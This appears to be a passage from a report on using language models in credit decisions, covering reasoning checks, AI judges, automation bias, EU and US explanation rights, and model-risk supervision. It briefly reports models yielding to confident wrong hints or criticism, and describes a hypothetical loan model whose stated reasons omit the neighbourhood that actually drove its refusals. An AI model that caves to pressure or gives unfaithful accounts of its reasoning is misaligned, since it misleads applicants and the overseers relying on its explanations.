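Checking a long chain of thought this way takes more time than most officers have. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, propose a system that splits the chain into small linked pieces and sends each to suitable checkers. Computer programs check arithmetic, language models check simple reasoning, and people check the hardest pieces. Several checkers vote on each piece, and the system combines the votes. For the loan, a program would check the 43%, and a person would judge whether the nine years make up for the seven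 months.

Checking each written step could find errors that a hurried officer would miss. It can't show that those steps produced the answer, so every step could pass even if the decision was based on the applicant's neighbourhood.

### A second model as judge

A bank that can't afford human checkers may use another language model to judge a model's reasoning. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested judges that were not given the right answer and checked only whether a model's steps supported its conclusion. On 500 school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B got 96.2% right, and 90.2% when the prompt included a confident but wrong hint. After a judge criticised its reasoning, its score rose to 96.6%.

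The recovery was possible because models often worked out the correct answer and then followed the hint instead. A judge can find this mismatch between the steps and the conclusion without knowing the correct answer. If the loan model's page gave reasons for approval but ended with a recommendation to refuse, a judge would probably notice.

Approval from an AI judge is weaker evidence. With GPT-4o as the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to be good at telling sound criticism from unsound, but the stronger GPT-5.2's assessment of the same responses showed that Claude often gave way to pressure. Across the models tested, pressure changed answers from right to wrong in 30.1% of cases on questions about cause and effect, compared with 2.1% in mathematics. Lending decisions seem closer to questions about cause and effect. The tested models are now old, so these rates are out of date, but a bank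 still has no simple way to know how a stronger judge would have assessed an answer.

Criticism from a judge can also lead a model to abandon correct answers. When Chang and Geng made the criticism sound more authoritative, GPT-3.5 abandoned more of its correct answers, and its overall accuracy did not improve.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.7% of cases. If they all fail on the same cases, the majority is wrong in 5%, the same as a single judge. The calculations by Huang and colleagues assume that checkers vote independently.

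This assumption looks doubtful for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the judge from a different provider is still worthwhile, but the bank should not treat its verdict as independent. The bank could measure how much the two models' errors overlap by testing both on files with known mistakes.

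### Proving which model ran

Unlike these checks, a cryptographic proof could reveal that a provider had quietly replaced the model, as Google did when it redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to its successor. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters, a short code that would almost certainly change if any parameter did. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that a model with this fingerprint produces this output from this input. The bank can check the proof without repeating the computation. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the bank learns nothing about the parameters from it.

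The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That would be far too slow for a chatbot, though perhaps acceptable for a single disputed loan. The leading commercial models are probably much larger.

Huang and colleagues note that work of this kind deals with whether a computation was correct, not with the quality of the reasoning. The bank could use a valid proof to show that the model in its contract had refused the applicant, but the proof would be equally valid if the refusal made no sense.

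### When there is no known answer

Lending, medicine and law often lack the ground truth needed to check a result. A borrower with a five-year loan may default in the fourth year, by which time the bank has probably replaced the model. The bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Suppose the bank approves 1,000 applicants and refuses 400, and 30 of the approved applicants default. The bank could see this 3% default rate whether the model had turned away 400 bad risks or 400 people at random. To tell the difference, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the people the model would refuse, but it would have to accept losses on some of those loans.

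Hospitals have a similar gap. A patient whom a model classifies as healthy is unlikely to have the biopsy that could show the model was wrong. If a patient recovers after a treatment the model suggested, the doctor often can't tell whether the patient would have recovered without it. Researchers sometimes use the opinion of a panel of doctors as the correct answer, but the doctors may disagree.

In law, people can have the same facts and still disagree about the answer. The judges in the split appeal cases used by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme read the same record and reached different conclusions. A higher court might later settle which side wins, but that would not make the losing view a mistake in the way that misreading a payslip is.

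Even people who think tested reliability is enough to justify using a black box need outcomes to test the model against. The bank can test the model's reading of income and time in a job on hundreds of files, because both have correct values. It has no correct value for how much weight seven months in a job deserves, so it can't test that part of the decision the same way.

### The loan officer as the final check

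That judgement usually falls to a person, and regulators often want one involved. The European Banking Authority has been working with national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee the processes AI handles, including repetitive back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

How much this protects the applicant depends on whether the officer would notice a bad recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence points against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong.

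| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

A later trial used advice from a language model, which is closer to the bank's situation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had each taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received correct advice throughout, and the other half received advice with planted errors in three cases. The doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

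The trial is small, and the gap overstates how far the errors misled people. The first group had correct advice on every case, which may explain some of its lead. The mammography figures have the same problem. Even so, the two studies together give a bank good reason to doubt that training and experience will be enough.

The loan officer may be in a weaker position than the radiologists, who at least had the scan in front of them. An officer who reads only the model's page sees the facts the model selected, in the order it put them. The bank could ask officers to read the file and record their own view before opening the page, but this would use up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

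The bank could also test its reviewers by slipping files with known mistakes into their work. If an officer caught only 12 of 40 misread payslips, the bank would know that the signature on a refusal offered little protection against that kind of error. It could not run the same test on the weight given to the employer's letter, because it has no correct answer to compare that with.

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, also questioned whether human review of individual outputs is an adequate control. They suggested that it matters more for firms to retain overall accountability (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

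At roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers said that AI agents challenge the idea of keeping a human in the loop (Bank of England, 2026). Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. These firms would save money if they needed fewer reviewers. Even so, an agent may take dozens of actions on one loan file, and an officer who signs at the end has not reviewed most of them.

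A senior manager with overall accountability has a reason to pay for larger tests and planted errors, but is no better able than the loan officer to find out whether this applicant would have repaid.

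## What must a person be told about an automated decision?

A bank that refuses someone credit must explain the refusal, even though it may never learn whether the applicant would have repaid. In the European Union, several laws give people a right to an explanation. US law has a narrower requirement that the bank give a short list of its specific reasons for refusing credit. Under both systems, the explanation must match how the bank actually reached the decision, which is difficult if the bank has only a page the model wrote.

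### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

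Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Scholars argued for years about whether this was a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its non-binding introduction. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) still describes the right as implicit.

A company might try to avoid both rights by pointing to a human who made the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, limited this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score, and a lender had refused someone credit because of it. The CJEU held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons.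 The duties under Article 22 then fall on the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

Article 22 may therefore still cover the bank's refusal, even though a loan officer signed it. The SCHUFA case concerned a score that one company sent to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when a bank's own model makes a recommendation and its officer approves it. But an officer who reads only the model's page and signs nearly every refusal draws strongly on the model's recommendation, in any ordinary sense of those words. The bank would have a better argument if its records showed that officers read the files and sometimes overruled the model.

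### A refused phone contract

The leading case on what an explanation must contain concerns a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It said that it had told her enough and that anything more was a trade secret.

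The information she received also seemed to contradict the refusal. It showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" requires.

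The Vienna court's own expert had proposed requiring the agency to disclose CK's data, its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation, but it did not adopt the expert's list. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Sending a formula or describing every step of the computation doesn't meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the process even if it is complex.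 The CJEU reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision, as Article 22 allows, unless they understand the reasons for it.

The bank therefore cannot meet this requirement by handing over the model's billions of parameters, or by saying that nobody can understand them. The model's page of reasoning is concise and intelligible enough, but it may not faithfully describe what the model "actually applied". The CJEU did not consider language models or say how a company should find out what its system applied. It did say that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the actual assessment, and why this differed from the result it had given CK. A bank would face a similar demand if the reasons in its letter differed from those indicated by tests of its model.

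A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law had generally denied access that would expose a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A bank that rents a closed model should check that its contract lets it obtain the provider's confidential material and pass it to a court.

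### Newer rights in the EU

The revised Consumer Credit Directive is more recent and fits the bank's case better. It has applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation and a review of the decision. These rights would apply even if a loan officer signed the decision. Directives take effect through national laws, which may vary in detail.

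The directive also restricts what lenders may consider. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) notes that an assessment must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A bank would find it hard to show that an applicant's neighbourhood qualifies.

The EU's AI Act adds a third right. Its Article 86, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* reproduces, lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that:

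- rest on the output of a high-risk system on the list in the Act's Annex III, other than systems for critical infrastructure;
- have legal or similarly significant effects; and
- in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The list includes systems for recruitment, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. But Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces Article 86 for credit scoring, which would make the article more useful to a rejected job applicant than to a rejected borrower. The displacement may be only partial, though. The directive requires an explanation of the assessment and its logic, so a borrower might still use Article 86 to ask what role the AI system played and what the officer did.

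It is also unclear when Article 86 takes practical effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (the amending regulation is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). Article 86 is in a different chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, so formally Article 86 already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk.

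A transitional rule further weakens the Article 86 right to an explanation. Except for systems that public authorities use, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after it. A bank that installed its loan model in 2026 could argue that it owes nobody an explanation until it makes such a change. Switching to a new language model might well count as a significant change.

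### Specific reasons in the United States

In the US, the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score.

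The CFPB commentary requires the reasons a lender gives to be factors it actually used. It sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the lender combines scoring with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If an officer does little more than sign what the model recommends, the applicant has arguably failed at the scoring stage.

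The CFPB once gave more direct guidance on algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. A second circular, from 2023, warned against reasons that were "overly broad, vague", in the text that Compliance Alliance reproduces. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the 67 documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions reported in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* that the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. Consumer lawyers can still use them in litigation, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025).

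Withdrawing the circulars removed the CFPB's interpretation but not the duty to give reasons. The CFPB also amended Regulation B in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. One removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could break the rule by harming one group more than another, even unintentionally. A statistical gap like the one between neighbourhoods in the mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues therefore no longer breaks this rule by itself. This makes accurate reasons more important, because the letter may be the applicant's only chance to learn that their address affected the decision.

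### Two letters for one refusal

Using the model's page, the bank could draft this letter for a US applicant, with the standard legal notices added:

> We cannot approve your application for a $20,000 loan. The principal reasons are that your debt payments are too high in relation to your income, you have been in your current job for only a short time, and your savings are low.

If it lent in the EU, it could write:

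> An AI system read your application form, payslips, bank statements and employer's letter, and recommended that we refuse the loan. A loan officer read the recommendation and agreed. Your debt payments (43% of your income), your seven months in your current job and your low savings counted against you, and your employer's letter did not outweigh them. If your debt payments had been 30% of your income, the system would probably have recommended approval. You can give us your view and ask a staff member to review the decision.

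Both letters sound like the work of a careful underwriter. To find out whether they are true, the bank could change one fact at a time and run each version of the file 20 times. Here are some invented results:

| Change to the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Debt payments at 30% of income instead of 43% | 5 |
| Three years in the job instead of seven months | 8 |
| Savings of six months' spending instead of under one | 17 |
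| Address in a different neighbourhood | 4 |

The tests support the first two reasons. The applicant does have low savings, and the reason looks natural in the letter, but changing the savings made almost no difference. The bank therefore has little basis for calling low savings a principal reason, though it can't be certain that the reason is false, because savings might have mattered in combination with something else.

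The neighbourhood made the biggest difference, and neither letter mentions it. If these results held up, the US letter would leave out a principal reason, and the European one would misdescribe the procedure the bank applied. Adding the neighbourhood would make the letters more accurate, but the bank would then be giving a reason it probably had no right to use. The bank should instead withdraw the refusal and have someone reassess the application without the model.

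A clerk could more easily catch a reason with no basis in the file, such as the credit history a model cited in the mortgage study. Nobody would discover the neighbourhood's influence unless they thought to test for it.

### The smallest change that would have helped

The European letter's statement about 30% is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the person's data that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularised the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They look for the smallest such change by choosing altered data x′ that minimise

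λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's real data, f is the model and y′ is the result the person wanted. The first part penalises missing that result, and a large λ makes the penalty heavy. The second part, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. It divides the change in each factor by how much that factor typically varies between people, so that months and percentages become comparable.

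Suppose a simple model starts at 100 points, subtracts 2 for each percentage point of income that goes on debt, and adds 1 for each month in the job. The pass mark is 35. The applicant, who spends 43% of income on debt and has been in the job for 7 months, scores 100 − 86 + 7 = 21, which is 14 points short. Applicants typically differ by 10 percentage points in the share of income that goes on debt and by 12 months in time in the job.

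| Debt payments | Time in job | Score | Distance from the real application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 7 months | 35 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| 39% | 13 months | 35 | 4/10 + 6/12 = 0.90 |
| 43% | 21 months | 35 | 14/12 = 1.17 |

Among these three options, the smallest change is to cut debt payments to 36% of income, so the bank would tell the applicant about that one. This could help the applicant spot a mistake. Suppose the 43% was wrong because the model had used take-home pay, and the correct figure was 34.4%. An applicant who knew the 36% threshold could see that they should have passed, which they could not have learned from the phrase "debt payments too high".

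In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU similarly suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

However, counterfactuals depend on how the bank measures distance. If time in the job typically varied by 24 months instead of 12, the third option's distance would fall to 0.58, and the bank would tell the applicant to stay in the job longer. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) identifies this dependence as a weakness, along with assumptions about which factors can change independently. For example, an applicant who moved to a better-paid job would lower their debt ratio, but their time in the job would go back to zero.

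A counterfactual can also be useful as evidence when the applicant can't act on it. Górski gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender would have approved them if they were 50 or younger. They can't become younger, but they can use the information to argue that the lender discriminated by age. A lender that knew of several changes that would reverse its decision would have an incentive to disclose a less embarrassing one. In the invented test results, the statement about debt payments is true but omits that the neighbourhood mattered even more.

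### Do current methods satisfy the law?

Górski argues that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the consumer learns nothing useful. The company may tell consumers only that a black box was involved, or give them formulas and weights without explaining how these relate to their situation. He wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification as well as a technical account, so that the lender must show why the decision was acceptable under the relevant rules.

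That would give applicants something they could argue with. But language models can easily produce justifications. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests on split appeal cases, models wrote competent analyses for opposite results, so a bank could get an equally respectable justification for refusing a loan or for granting it. EU and US law also require an account of what the lender actually did, which a justification can't establish. Górski's proposal therefore works only if the bank keeps the technical part and makes it more reliable than it usually is now.

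SmarterArticles describes two other criticisms from 2026. A systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that research meant to connect explainable AI with the law mostly fails to do so. Three researchers in Germany showed that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. SHAP's shares, for instance, add up the same way whether the score is right or wrong.

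This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to prove that the bank misjudged them. It matters less under the US rule, which requires the lender to identify the factors it considered but doesn't require it to prove that it weighed them correctly. A greater problem under that rule is that the list of factors may be unstable. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods* notes that SHAP and LIME are sensitive to assumptions, such as which other applicants serve as the comparison. Two competent analysts could therefore give the same applicant different principal reasons.

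### How much should the applicant get?

There is a good case for keeping explanations short. Most applicants would learn more from three accurate reasons than from a page of model output. A fuller explanation might also expose other people's data, as the Vienna expert's list of scores could have done, or help applicants tailor their documents to a known threshold. The law largely allows short explanations. The CJEU cited official guidelines under which companies should explain simply the criteria they relied on, but need not disclose the full algorithm. US lenders do not have to say why a factor counted against someone.

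A short explanation gives the lender more choice over what to leave out, and the applicant can do little to check it. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify that the decision rested on the information she received. The CJEU pointed to her right to check her own data but did not clearly give her a way to test the explanation.

Its procedure for trade secrets suggests a sensible division, in which the applicant could receive a few plain reasons and an authority or a court could see the material behind them. In the running case, the applicant would get a letter of a few lines, and the results of all 100 test runs would be kept on file.

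## How do supervisors treat models they cannot fully validate?

A refusal letter covers one application, but the bank's supervisor also wants to know whether the model is fit to judge applications at all. Validators normally assess this by studying how the model works, which data its developers used and how its outputs compared with later outcomes, but a bank that rents a language model can do only some of these checks.

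European drug inspectors proposed keeping language models out of the most important manufacturing decisions. US bank regulators left language models out of their main guidance on models. Canada's bank supervisor and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are willing to accept AI models and base their requirements on the risk of each use.

### Identical outputs in drug factories

Companies that make medicines for the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules for making every batch to the same standard and keeping records that prove it. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates, opened a consultation on *Annex 22*, a draft GMP annex about AI. It concerns critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a camera system that rejects cracked vials.

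The draft allows only models that are both static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning they give identical outputs for identical inputs. It therefore concludes that language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Manufacturers may use them for other work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs suit the purpose.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow. A manufacturer could download an open language model, freeze it and run it in a deterministic mode like SGLang's. The system would then meet both conditions, and the draft would still exclude it. The controls for permitted models give better reasons for caution:

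- An expert in the process sets the pass marks before testing. The model may not do worse than whatever it replaces, so if human inspectors catch 92% of cracked vials, it must catch at least that share.
- The test data cover every relevant subgroup, such as each factory site or type of defect. The people who develop and train the model must never have had access to these data.
- During testing, the system records which features contributed to each result, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. Reviewers check that these features are relevant before they approve the results.
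- The system logs how confident the model is, and the manufacturer considers having it answer "undecided" when confidence is very low.
- After approval, staff assess every change to the model or the process around it and decide whether to test again.

The check on features can catch a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. If most of the cracked vials in the test photographs came from a production line with a brighter lamp, a model could score well by rejecting vials with glare on them. A heat map would probably expose this. The draft requires the check only during testing, so a manufacturer would not have to explain every rejected vial, whereas a lender must give reasons to each applicant it refuses.

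### Objections to the exclusion

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that a language model from an outside provider would have trouble meeting four of these controls even if regulators lifted the exclusion. The manufacturer has never seen the training text, so it can't show that its test cases, or near copies of them, were missing from it. The model's explanations are also generated text and may not describe what it computed. A high probability for a token doesn't mean the sentence is true, so a confidence threshold may let false statements through. The provider may also change the model without the manufacturer noticing.

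He also disputes the focus on identical outputs. Drug makers already validate processes that vary, such as laboratory tests that use living cells, by measuring the variation and keeping it within limits. They also depend on people, who may answer the same question differently from one day to the next, and they manage this with training, procedures and named responsibility.

This is a convincing argument that variation alone shouldn't be disqualifying. But the comparison with people is limited, because a fault in a widely used model could affect every factory that relies on it, while an inspector's bad habit affects that inspector's work.

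Drapeau adds that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate, so they can't tell whether a model meets the required pass mark. The requirement still seems reasonable, because a firm that doesn't know how often its staff make mistakes can't show that the model makes fewer.

The draft also lets manufacturers test a model less if an operator makes the final decision. They must then monitor the operator's training and consistency as they would for any manual task, and may also need someone to review every output.

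A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows how such review can fail. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, advised a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, or departures from approved procedure. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site had never received a high rating. The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words from its training data, such as "sterile", it rated the risk as low or medium, even for some deviations that should have been rated high.

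Bhandari concludes that some errors show up only across hundreds of outputs. The case also supports the draft's rule on subgroups. If the company had tested the tool separately at each site, it would probably have found the fault before anyone relied on the ratings.

### Will the exclusion survive?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), whose inspectors' group is drafting the annex, reports that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to allow language models in critical applications under a robust, risk-based framework. The regulators took no position. In May, the EMA's Brendan Cuddy told Bioprocess Online (2026) that the feedback favoured judging AI by how firms use it rather than purely by the type of technology.

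The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Outside experts spoke on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed their contributions in private on the second. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) mostly concern guardrails, which are controls that block or flag a model's bad outputs. The agency asked how reliably guardrails catch invented data, how they can keep working when the underlying model changes, and what evidence would justify relying on them. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

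Drapeau says he reads the workshop as a sign that regulators are seriously reconsidering the exclusion. They have not yet changed the text, and Bhandari wrote on 4 November that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors' work plan calls for sending a final version to the European Commission by the end of 2026. In February the agency also expected publication by then, but minutes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026) give early 2027 as the publication date.

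### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

US banks worked for 15 years under guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011, usually called SR 11-7. Validators had to assess whether a model's design was conceptually sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Banks also had to validate models they bought and were expected to ask suppliers for evidence about design and testing.

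Some banks found the validation guidance burdensome. It called full validation "at some fixed interval" good practice, and the OCC (2025) reported that some banks had taken this to mean every year. Even small, simple banks had run full annual validations or hired their own modelling teams. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, asked for clarification but still considered the framework an effective foundation for managing AI (CBA, 2025).

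On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, known as SR 26-2, which keeps the same three parts of validation. It is meant mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The main changes include a narrower definition of a model and lighter expectations for validating suppliers' products, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates.

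A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves which controls such systems need. The guidance therefore probably covers a credit scorecard but not a language model that does the same job. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

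The exclusion matters less than it might seem, because SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank with a language model mainly loses an agreed description of good validation, which would be useful when staff and examiners disagree about whether the bank has tested enough.

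Two American Banker articles interpret the omission differently. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too quickly for a fixed framework and that banks still have to govern it. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* emphasises how much bankers now have to work out alone. Both can be right, since a bank with a large risk department may welcome the freedom, while a smaller one may struggle to know where to start.

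The agencies promised to publish a request for information about managing model risk, particularly banks' use of AI, "in the near future". In May, the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, and four other agencies published a similar request in 2021, before banks had access to today's language models.

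### What examiners ask in the meantime

Examiners are already looking at banks' use of AI without waiting for new guidance. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, June 2026) reported that regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for their examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

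The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework that Better Markets criticised for neglecting refused applicants. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for all kinds of AI. The framework deals mainly with generative and agentic systems, so it partly fills the gap that SR 26-2 left, and credit decisions are among the uses it lists.

Under the framework, a bank may classify a system more by what could go wrong, how much authority it has to act and how closely people oversee it than by how advanced the technology is. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

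According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may also adapt validation to some of the difficulties language models pose, including varying outputs and reliance on a provider that keeps updating the model. The law firm's summary also warns that a system's opacity can make outcomes harder to explain, although the bank's legal obligations stay the same.

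Almost everything in the framework is optional. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The bank in the running case can use the framework to predict an examiner's questions, but the framework doesn't define what counts as passing. Examiners may also have less power to insist on good answers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing growing risks from AI, urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

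### Canada and the Bank for International Settlements

Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, kept AI within its general rules on models. Its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers AI and machine learning at federally regulated banks and insurers and sets stricter expectations for riskier models. As of July 2026, these firms had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions, according to *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026).

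A Canadian bank therefore knows that its language model needs validation, while an American bank can't tell from SR 26-2 whether its own does. But bringing a model into scope doesn't make it easier to understand, so the Canadian bank still has to find evidence that will satisfy its supervisor.

In a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that rules on model risk often implicitly require explainability, since it is hard to judge whether a model's design is sound without understanding the model. Applied strictly, these rules could prevent banks from using models that perform better than their current ones. The researchers suggest that supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that the bank assesses the risks properly and adds safeguards. When banks use models to calculate how much capital they must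 hold, supervisors could restrict the models to certain types of lending or set a minimum requirement that applies whatever the model calculates.

This is a sensible compromise if the bank can prove that the model performs better. It is harder to apply to a loan model whose advantage is reading letters and weighing unusual circumstances, because the bank may wait years for evidence that those judgements were good. A capital floor protects the bank's depositors and creditors, but not applicants whom the model wrongly refuses.

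### The FDA and credibility for one purpose

The FDA's approach to AI in drug decisions starts from the question that a model will help answer. Its January 2025 guidance, which Drapeau still described as a draft in August 2026, concerns AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company follows seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence will count.
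3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The risk in step three depends on how much influence the model has and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model decides which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying for monitoring. Both influence and consequence are high, so the company needs strong evidence. In another, a model checks how full vials are, but staff also test the volume in samples before releasing a batch. The model has less influence, so weaker evidence may be enough.

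If the evidence falls short, the company can test more, add controls, change the model, give it less influence or drop it. This approach is more flexible than Annex 22, because it doesn't make approval depend on whether a model is deterministic. It is also less predictable, because a company may not know whether its evidence is adequate until it talks to the agency.

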